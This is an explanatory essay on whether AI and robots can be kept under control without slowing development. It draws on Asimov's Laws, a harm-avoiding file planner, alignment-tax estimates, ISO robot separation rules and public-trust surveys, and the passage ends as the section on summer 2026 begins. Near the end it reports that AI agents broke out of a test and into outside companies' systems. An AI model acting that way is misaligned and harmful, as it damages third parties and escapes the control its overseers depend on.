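# Controlling AI without slowing its development

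## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni warned in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994) that society "will reject autonomous agents unless we have some credible means of making them safe". An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers and company heads now make a broader claim, that people will accept robots and AI systems once these are credibly under control, and that developers can achieve this control without slowing down. Control here means people's ability to keep a machine within limits they have set, and to correct or stop it. Safety and progress hardly compete if the claim is right; otherwise, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

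Weld and Etzioni asked mostly technical questions: how to define "harm" formally, how an agent can avoid doing harm without endless computation, what it should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from hurting herself. They developed a planning algorithm that addresses some of these questions. The line about society is a prediction, and they credited the worry behind it to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

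### Asimov's robots and their frightened public

When Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, he was tired of the genre's stock plot, in which an inventor builds a creature that destroys him. He called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex, and Aberystwyth University's notes on technophobia quote his definition, "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He wrote that his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", in a passage reprinted in Clarke (1993), *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*.

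Engineers build safeguards into machines, and Asimov's safeguards for robots were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he and his editor John W. Campbell drew up in 1940. A robot may not injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless an order would break the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so would break either of the first two. In the stories, the Laws are part of the robot's brain, so a robot cannot choose to ignore them.

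Asimov defended the idea by comparing robots to household objects. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, wiring has insulation, pressure cookers have safety valves, and a robot is "simply another artifact". EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, dates the argument to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*. Only some of his examples support the comparison's suggestion that safety can be added without limiting what a tool can do. A hilt takes nothing away from a knife, and if anything lets the cook press harder, but a safety valve caps the pressure when a cook in a hurry might want more. Much of the current argument about AI is over whether its safeguards are more like the hilt or the valve.

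In Asimov's own stories, the Laws often have drawbacks. Clarke, an information technology consultant who read the stories as thought experiments in engineering, describes one in which people have to work for short periods in fairly harmless gamma radiation, and the robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials therefore obtain robots with half of the First Law missing. These robots cannot injure anyone, but they do not have to prevent injuries. This stops the unwanted rescues but creates a hazard, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall.

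The public in Asimov's fiction stays afraid of robots despite the Laws. In one story, a robot that looks human stands for public office and has to hide what it is, because discovery would lose it the election and bring tighter restrictions on other robots. The manufacturers try to reassure people, sometimes by concealing the truth. In a 1974 story, two robots advise their maker to begin with mechanical birds and insects, which are too limited to need the Laws, so that people will come to accept robots as they get used to having them around.

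This is fiction, so it is evidence of what Asimov found plausible, not of how real crowds behave. Still, his characters have better reasons to worry than the word "unreasoning" suggests. Clarke cites a plot in which a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Neither robot knows it is taking part in a murder. A character complains that the First Law means only that a robot may not *knowingly* do harm, and that roboticists have defrauded the public by leaving that word out.

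In 2007 Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, called public fear the biggest hurdle that intelligent robots would have to overcome. He also e-mailed a handful of AI and robotics researchers to ask whether anyone could build the Three Laws of Robotics, the proposed cure for that fear, into a real machine. He put their replies on a University of Memphis web page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. He wrote only to people he had met or whose papers he knew, so the replies don't show how common these views were among researchers, but readers can still judge the objections on their merits.

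Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College replied that most robots could not even recognise a person as a person. To follow the First Law, they would also need a concept of harm and a good idea of what each possible action would lead to. He thought a deeper difficulty was that the behaviour of a robot that could do all this would emerge from many low-level systems, and no engineer would know the internal language in which to write the rule. David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon University thought no one could know with absolute certainty whether a given instruction would drive a robot through a human being. The robot should look before it moves, but looking can fail, and looking is itself an action whose consequences need checking.

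Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, objected that "harm" is vague and that preventing harm to one person can cause harm to another. He also thought it would sometimes be wrong to impose such laws on a machine as intelligent as a person. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California was more favorable, writing that although robotics textbooks leave the Laws out, their goals are a priority for any robot that interacts with people.

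McCauley concluded that the duty falls on roboticists, who should hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath. Etzioni later proposed in the *New York Times* that an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, a rule listed in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*. Both men had come to rely less on a rule inside the machine and more on the people responsible for it, and company heads now talk about control in much the same way.

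### The three parts of the claim

In its present form the claim has three parts:

1. People accept autonomous machines once these are credibly safe.
2. Making them safe need not slow development.
3. Acceptance then brings more use and more development.

Different people hold different parts of the claim. Asimov comes closest to the first part, about acceptance. He believed that people can use technology responsibly and so have no reason to fear it. People often quote Weld and Etzioni here, though their sentence is a weaker claim than it appears.

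Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the clearest current spokesman for the second part of the claim, about speed. In September 2026 he said that AI development should go "as fast as we can", in an interview that CBS News announced in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He also said that companies should never ship products that are unsafe or not ready, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that laboratories unable to control their models should not ship them, and that he backed auditors. He thinks new laws are unnecessary, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. Nvidia sells the hardware that developers use to build AI, so Huang has a commercial interest in speed.

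However, he also said that a company that feels its AI development is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and then continue. In practice, the speed of "as fast as we can" therefore depends on how often companies have to pause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the most advanced models are already improving faster than the means of controlling them, and he has urged the leading developers to slow down deliberately. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have backed him, Yeni Şafak reports. Everyone in this dispute opposes releasing a machine that its makers cannot control. They disagree about the factual question of whether control can keep up with development at full speed.

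Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who also says that AI laboratories need not slow down, comes closest to making the third part of the claim, about growth. He thinks trust and alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend) are becoming the capabilities that set one model or agent apart from another. Business Today quotes him as saying, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." That is a prediction about which company wins. Customers could all move to the most trusted laboratory without the public using more AI, so his remark supports the third part only if trust also brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

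### Necessary is not sufficient

Weld and Etzioni wrote that society will reject agents unless there is a credible means of making them safe. By their account, credible safety is necessary for acceptance, but it does not follow that credible safety produces acceptance, which the modern claim depends on.

Roboticists and their critics have named many other obstacles to the adoption of robots. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, who has worked in the field for almost five decades, says that people judge how clever a robot is by its appearance, and that a robot which falls short of that expectation "will not be accepted". He adds that robots sharing a space with people must not take away those people's agency, especially when the robots are failing. A harmless robot could break both rules if it were less clever than it looked and blocked a doorway.

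Clarke expected opposition from people with jobs or profits to lose, people who find humanoid machines repulsive, and people who feel that building superior artifacts degrades humanity. He wrote that the backlash could be considerable if a robot economy arrived without fair adjustments. Better safeguards don't address the objections of workers who oppose robots for doing their jobs well.

The word "credible" raises a further problem, because people respond to what they believe about a machine, and those beliefs can be wrong in either direction. Asimov's public fears robots that almost never hurt anyone, but a real public might just as easily trust a system only because it hasn't failed yet.

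Even the necessary half of the claim needs testing. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written shortly after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards, which made some legitimate uses harder. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike cautioned that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways, and an image generator is very different from an autonomous agent. Still, the example suggests that users will adopt a less restricted product when they see little danger in it.

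### How developers build a language model, and what an agent adds

Most of the systems in dispute are language models or contain one. To build one, a developer first pretrains a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on a huge amount of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model contains a lot of information but has not yet been trained to be helpful. The developer then trains it further, which includes safety training meant to make it decline harmful requests and behave as intended. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes one version of this process. The developer collects example prompts and good answers and trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer uses its scores to train the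 language model towards preferred behaviour. After people have evaluated the result, the company releases it, usually through an app or as a paid service for other programmers, and may add filters or limits on who can use what. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Software gives the model a goal, carries out the action it selects, and feeds back the result so that it can select another, possibly for hours. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage before anyone notices, for instance by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's mistake is limited to the text it produces.

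Blank's remark about the unknown internal language applies well here, because no engineer can write a First Law directly into a model's weights. Developers get the behaviour they want by training, and the same training makes the model both helpful and safe, which is one reason the burden of safety alone is hard to isolate.

### Four things that safety can cost

A safety constraint is any limit, imposed to prevent harm, on what a system may do, how developers train it or who may use it. People in the field call the losses it causes the alignment tax or safety tax, a term that *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The word "tax" covers at least four different losses.

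A constraint can reduce a model's capability, meaning the best it can do, which is usually measured by test scores. Leike proposed expressing this loss as the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one to match the old model's quality, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100%.

A constraint can also make a model less useful to its users, and test scores may not reflect this loss. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, at first did worse than its predecessor GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI then reversed most of the decline. Users still preferred InstructGPT on average, even when it had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Conversely, a model may keep its test scores but irritate users by refusing reasonable requests.

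The developer's own speed also depends on staff, money and calendar time. Leike guessed that making InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The training steps after pretraining took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but about three by the time of his essay, because the company could reuse data and code. He expected such savings to run out because more capable models would eventually need new techniques. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes between performance, cost and date. For example, it rates systems produced by value learning, the attempt to train advanced systems to have human values, as very competitive in performance and fairly competitive in cost, but likely to arrive late.

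The last is the pace of the whole field, meaning how fast the best available systems become more capable. One developer's delay may not affect it. If a laboratory spends three extra months on safety while an equally advanced rival releases on schedule, only the laboratory is delayed. If the laboratory was well ahead, its delay holds back the capability of the best available system until the laboratory releases or a rival catches up.

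Huang and Amodei disagree about the pace of the field. Comparing one model's scores before and after safety training measures its capability. Even if the comparison showed no loss, it would not settle their disagreement, because the delay comes from the months spent finding out whether the training worked.

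## How does a safety rule limit a robot?

Two older kinds of machine are easier to study than a language model because engineers wrote down their safety rules. One is a planning program that Weld and Etzioni presented in the 1994 paper that contains their warning about society. The other is the industrial robot arm that works next to people.

### An agent that may not destroy files

Weld and Etzioni wrote about software agents that carry out orders on a user's computer. Suppose the user tells an agent to free disk space. The agent could do this quickly by deleting large files, but one of them might be the only copy of somebody's thesis. It would then have obeyed the order and done harm, because the user didn't think to mention backups.

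A program called a planner picks the agent's actions. It has a description of the conditions each available action requires and the effects it has, and it searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to this search, so that a user can state once what the agent must leave alone.

*Dont-disturb* takes a condition and rules out any action that would make it false. In the disk example, the condition is that each file either still exists or has a copy on backup tape. The rule covers only changes the agent makes itself, so it doesn't require recovering a file that vanished without a backup before the agent started.

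*Restore* is looser and lets the agent violate the condition while it works, as long as the condition holds again by the time it finishes. For example, an agent that has to decompress files to search them would compress them again afterwards.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's order. If the only way to free disk space is to destroy files that have no backup, the agent leaves the disk full. The order takes priority over a restore constraint, so an agent that can do the job but can't tidy up afterward still does the job. The difference makes sense because a destroyed file may be gone for good, while somebody can always compress a file later.

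Now suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no backup. That would break the dont-disturb constraint, and the planner has four ways of dealing with the conflict:

- *Disavow.* The planner checks whether the harmful effect already held at the start. If it did, the agent isn't responsible for it and the action can stay in the plan. This doesn't help with paper.tex, which still exists.
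- *Confront.* Some actions do harm only in certain circumstances, and the planner can add steps to prevent those circumstances. If the clean-up command skipped write-protected files, for example, the agent could protect paper.tex first.
- *Evade.* The constraint permits the deletion of a file that has a backup, so the planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space, such as compressing files.

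Evading suits the user best because she gets her space and keeps her paper, but it takes extra time and requires a tape drive. An agent without a tape drive has to use another method, such as compression, which may not free enough space.

Checking an action against the constraints also takes computing time, in proportion to the number of its effects multiplied by the number of terms in the constraints. Five effects and twenty terms make about a hundred comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. The effect on the search for a plan is harder for the user to predict. Removing unsafe actions leaves the planner with fewer options to examine, which can make it faster. But the remaining safe plans may be longer, and longer plans are much harder to find. With ten choices at every step, one extra step multiplies the number of possible plans by ten. If no safe plan exists, the search may never finish.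 The same constraint could therefore speed the agent up on one task and stall it on the next.

Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows the state of its world completely and correctly, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. These simplifications are tolerable for a program that manages files. For a physical robot, they closely resemble the assumptions that Blank and Bourne, in their replies to McCauley, thought nobody could rely on.

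### A duty to prevent all harm

A dont-disturb constraint only stops an agent from doing harm, whereas Asimov's First Law also requires a robot to prevent it. Weld and Etzioni warned that an agent with a duty to prevent all harm might never do any useful work, because there is always some harm it could be preventing instead.

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" describes a mild case of this, in which robots rescue workers from gamma radiation. The workers have decided that a short exposure is acceptable, but the First Law gives the robots no way to defer to that decision, so it obstructs the job until officials weaken it. Clarke concludes from the story that someone has to audit what is actually in each robot's brain. The story also suggests that a safety rule can create danger if it is too obstructive, because people will look for a way to switch part of it off.

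Clarke points out that in many of Asimov's stories a robot can't act without some risk to a human. A useful robot therefore has to judge how much risk to tolerate. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her, causing a small injury to save her life.

A robot that weighs one rule against another can get stuck. In "Runaround", a weakly worded order to approach a dangerous spot exactly balances a robot's strong drive to protect itself, so the robot circles the spot and never finishes the job, even though neither rule forbids it. A planner that always puts dont-disturb first can't get stuck this way, though the user may find its refusals just as unhelpful.

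### The distance between a person and a robot arm

Traditional industrial robots work in separate areas from people. A robot that shares a workspace with people has to slow down or stop when somebody comes close. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how in its 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, uses sensors to monitor the area around the robot's arm. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes these as external observer systems that engineers build into the workplace.

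The method requires a protective separation distance, which is the gap the robot needs in order to stop before a person can reach it. In words, the formula is:

required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + margins

The first term covers how far the person walks from when the sensor detects her until the arm stops. The next two cover how far the arm moves in that time, first at full speed while the system reacts and then while braking. The margins allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers have to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

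ISO has since moved this rule into its main standard for industrial robots. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025). The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2011 edition did not deal with collaborative robotics and that ISO/TS 15066 filled the gap. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition, because only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be safe to work beside. For example, a robot arm with good safety features is still dangerous if it is swinging a blade.

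The faster the arm moves, the more space the rule requires between it and the person. For example, suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system takes 0.1 s to react, the arm brakes at a constant 2.5 m/s² and the margins are zero.

| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Braking distance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.36 m |
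| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.58 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 2.44 m |

At 1 m/s, the arm has to stop if the person comes within about 1.10 m. At 0.25 m/s, it can keep moving until the person is about 0.36 m away, but each movement takes four times as long. Somebody who hands parts to a robot all day stands well within a metre of it, so for much of the shift the robot would have to run at the slow speed or stop.

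Most of the required distance at 1 m/s comes from the person's walking, and engineers can shorten it without slowing the arm. If the arm braked twice as hard, it would need only 0.68 m. If a sensor showed that the person was moving at 0.5 m/s, and she kept to that speed while the arm stopped, it would need 0.55 m. However, a large robot with a heavy load can't brake very hard without straining its drive or damaging the workpiece.

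Published figures can understate the required distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensing methods, calculates 0.236 m for the UR10e, a widely sold light arm, before allowing for uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation assumes a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that braked evenly to a stop from 5 m/s in 0.1 s would travel 25 cm, so the required distance at that speed is probably closer to 0.44 m. The assumed reaction time of 4 ms also covers only the robot's control loop, not the sensor.

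ISO's other main method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch a person as long as it doesn't press or strike too hard. The 2025 edition has separate limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot traps a body part against something, and transient contact, where the person can recoil. Annex M gives these limits as guidance. This method also slows the robot. An arm moving twice as fast carries four times the energy into a collision, so limiting the force of contact in practice also limits speed and load.

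### What the distance costs a factory

The formula gives the distance for a given speed, but real installations are usually cruder. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) found that integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines, often rely on fixed zones or on a sensor that only detects whether anyone is there. In the simulated workplace they studied, the robot stands still when a person is within 1.2 m, moves at a quarter of full speed up to 1.5 m and at half speed up to 1.9 m, and reaches full speed only at somewhat over 2 m. These slowdowns lower output and make it hard to predict how long a job will take, which makes it harder to schedule everything that depends on it.

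A robot that must stop when someone enters the zone around it can be stopped by people who are only walking past. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) shows why this makes it hard to choose the size of the zone. A large zone allows the robot to move fast, but more passers-by walk into it, and each one causes a stop and a restart. A small zone reduces these interruptions but forces the robot to run slowly. The best size depends on how much foot traffic passes the cell (the robot and its immediate workspace), and nobody knows that when the cell is first set up, so engineers plan for the worst case.

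Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, put cameras in two working cells at two companies and recorded where people walked over several shifts. They then replayed the recorded paths against each zone size that the safety formula allowed. For each size, they added up the time the robot would lose by stopping and by running slowly, and they recommended the size with the smallest total. In one cell this cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The researchers acknowledge that two cells are very few, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing all the data. Still, if the gain is real, the cells had been losing roughly a twelfth of their possible output because their zones were larger than the safety formula required.

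Laboratory work has produced larger gains. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and others on a controller that keeps recalculating the zone while the robot moves. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066, which means the fixed zones made the job take up to about two and a half times as long. Compared with an earlier method that also adjusted the zones, it cut task time by up to 26.5%. These are best cases, and they assume that the system always knows where the person is. On a factory floor, machinery blocks the cameras' view and people move unpredictably.

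All these figures compare different ways of applying the safety rule. None compares the rule with having no rule, which would mean running a fast arm beside people without protection. The figures show that much of the loss comes from not knowing where people are, and sensors can reduce that part. The rest comes from how fast people walk and how quickly a heavy arm can stop, which software can do little to change.

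A robot that slows down when people come close still trades speed for safety, although some vendors claim to have ended this compromise. Mantis Robotics (2026) made that claim when it announced a certified arm that works without fences at up to 10 m/s. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, which should spare it many needless stops, but it still slows down around anyone who works within its reach. The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard about the robot itself, so a buyer still has to assess the complete application.

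Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey, by their own institute and a sister institute, of German integrators, the people who install these systems. In it, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often. These are opinions rather than measurements of output, and integrators have an interest in looser rules. The integrators also reported that 43.8% of their problems in putting robots to work involved the risk assessment, the formal study of what could go wrong, which they found slow and subjective.

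This paperwork may explain why the researchers couldn't find a third company willing to join the camera trial, despite the 9% gain. Firms worried about data protection, and they didn't want to change a safety arrangement that had passed inspection, because any change means a new risk assessment. In the survey, only 32% of integrators thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell that was already running. These firms kept a stricter zone than they needed and accepted slower work, unlike Asimov's officials, who weakened a safety rule to get the work done. The researchers recommend choosing the zone before the cell goes into service, when the choice needs no extra approval.

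The companies that did join insisted on one condition, that the cameras could not control the robot. The system only makes suggestions, and a safety engineer decides whether to adopt them. A mistake by the cameras can lead to a poor suggestion but can't remove the protection already in place. The firms were willing to try something new in a working factory because it left their existing safeguards alone, which fits the idea that credible control helps acceptance. But all the other firms were reluctant, which shows that credible control may not be enough.

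### Robots that fall over when they stop

All these rules assume that a stopped robot is safe. That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If somebody cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In a report on humanoid robots, the engineers' association IEEE (2025) concluded that most existing standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

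None of the older standards properly covers an industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps in its notice proposing a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill these gaps, whether the robot has two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which ISO asks its committee members for comments.

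Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published in about May 2028. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, she says that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and that three years is fast for a standard. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies before then, from 20 January 2027. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide to the regulation found that none of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published.

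Research on robot safety has also fallen behind in some areas. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or the social side of safety, although a networked robot that walks around a home raises all of these questions.

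Missing safety standards have evidently not stopped companies from designing humanoid robots. China had developed more than 400 models by July 2026, over half of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government wants to be able to deploy tens of thousands of these robots. It presented a first national system of standards early in 2026, with a part on safety and ethics, as Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* reports. In August it published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. It is harder to tell whether the lack of standards has kept humanoids out of factories, since the robots also have trouble with dust, reflections and long hours of continuous work.

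Franklin thinks a standard will help the industry grow, because companies that meet a shared international rule can sell the same robot in many countries. She represents that industry and promotes its standards, but her argument is plausible, and the Chinese draft contains a similar one about large-scale use. A standard can thus slow each robot down and still increase the number in use. The first ISO standard won't show whether this happens in homes or shops, because it applies only to workplaces that keep the public out.

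## Do people accept AI more when it is under control?

A safety standard increases the use of robots only if people are willing to have safe robots around, and "acceptance" is a loose word for that willingness. A woman who has just had a hospital scan may tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI, yet be willing to let a program read the scan as long as a radiologist reads it too. She may then paste the report into ChatGPT, and later vote for a candidate who promises to restrict AI. Her stated trust, willingness to use a system, actual use and political consent can all differ, so evidence about one is often a poor guide to the others.

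### Letting people correct a forecast

Statistical formulas usually forecast better than people, but people often refuse to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, attribute much of this refusal to the formulas' mistakes. In their earlier experiments, most participants chose a formula over their own judgement when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it err, they were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had also seen the formula beat the human. This casts doubt on the idea that people accept a machine once it is credibly safe, because honest evidence of a good but imperfect record put participants off.

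The 2016 paper tested whether people would go back to using an algorithm if they had a little control over it. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school seniors on a maths test. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model was available and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

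One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Two other groups faced the same choice but could change the model's forecasts within limits. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and used them as they liked. The second study repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits.

| What participants could change if they chose the model | Chose it, first study | Chose it, second study |
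|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

The groups that could change the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately and earned more. They were no better at judging students, but more of them relied on the model, and they changed its forecasts by less than they were allowed to. People who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and people who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

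An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5, so people probably didn't choose the model because they could fix it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care surprisingly little about how much. In a third study, people who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, rated it more highly relative to their own judgement and were more likely to use it again. A nearly useless correction worked about as well as a substantial one, which should encourage companies that want acceptance but worry anyone who hopes that acceptance will depend on how safe the AI really is.

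The effect may also not be specific to machines. In a supplementary study, people were more willing to use an earlier human participant's forecasts when they could modify them. Participants had at most a few dollars at stake, and correcting a number is much easier than catching an agent's mistake in time.

People don't always start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and among people with forecasting expertise. This fits fairly well with Dietvorst's results, since people accept an algorithm in place of a stranger but want some say when it replaces their own judgement.

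Human oversight is a stronger form of control than a two-percentile adjustment, and a poll suggests that people want it even when AI is more accurate. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who they would want to read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% only the human and 3% only the AI. Most of those who wanted a human therefore wanted the AI as well.

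Human oversight persuades fewer people to accept AI when the AI is judging them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More people, 34% for hiring and 26% for parole, would let AI assist if a human kept the final decision. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it.

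These answers are about imaginary systems, and people may behave differently when the supervised option is slow or expensive. Still, the answers match the experiments and the decision by the two factories in the Fraunhofer IPA trial to let cameras suggest a safety distance but not control the robot. People are more willing to accept a machine when somebody can overrule it, though how willing they are depends a lot on what the machine is deciding.

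### Use has grown without trust

The largest survey of trust in AI, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG produced it. The New Times reports that 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

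Many of these people relied on AI more than their answers about trust would suggest, and judging by that reliance, the problem is too much trust. 66% said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

American surveys show use of AI and trust in it diverging over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. The share who had ever used a chatbot had risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect, even though younger adults use chatbots much more than older ones.

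The Rutgers researchers found a steeper rise. Among their respondents, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, while confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%. They recruited volunteers online instead of sampling at random, so AI users may be overrepresented and the trend is more informative than the level. Of the people who used AI every day, 48% said they were worried about it. Among workers, 31% said their job required them to use AI, so their use is weak evidence of acceptance. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

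ChatGPT, the biggest single case, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's own count in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A couple of months earlier, the company's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another firm. Nobody can say how many users ChatGPT would have had without the incident, but the public kept using it after OpenAI had visibly lost control of its agents. Weld and Etzioni's prediction that society would reject agents without a credible means of making them safe looks wrong here, at least if rejecting them means not using them.

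A defender of the prediction could reply that a chatbot is hardly an autonomous agent. Its users can ignore or rewrite every answer, much like Dietvorst's participants when they could adjust the model. If so, everyday use depends on users' control over the results they get, and they may give little thought to whether the laboratory can control its most advanced system. This would explain why people kept using chatbots after the summer's news. It also suggests that the argument will become less reassuring as people hand whole tasks to agents and stop checking each step.

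People who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest more often than concerns about data privacy or accuracy. For a Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users to rate five possible reasons, and six in ten called lack of interest a major one. Fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use chatbots. About 70% thought it unlikely that they would use one in the next year. Better safeguards might reassure people worried about privacy or mistakes, but they wouldn't give uninterested people a reason to start.

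Trust might instead grow with use over time. Heavy users are less negative about AI than non-users. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled Americans in February and March, 34% of heavy users viewed AI negatively and 23% positively, compared with 46% and 11% of non-users. But people who like AI are more likely to become heavy users, and even heavy users were negative on balance. Over the year in which chatbot use was spreading quickly, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

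### What changed after the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 were a natural test of whether public acceptance of AI depends on control. Several companies had to admit that their agents had broken into outside systems. Leaders of AI developers then called for a slowdown, and in an Ipsos poll for Reuters that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed that news. If acceptance depended closely on control, it should have dropped.

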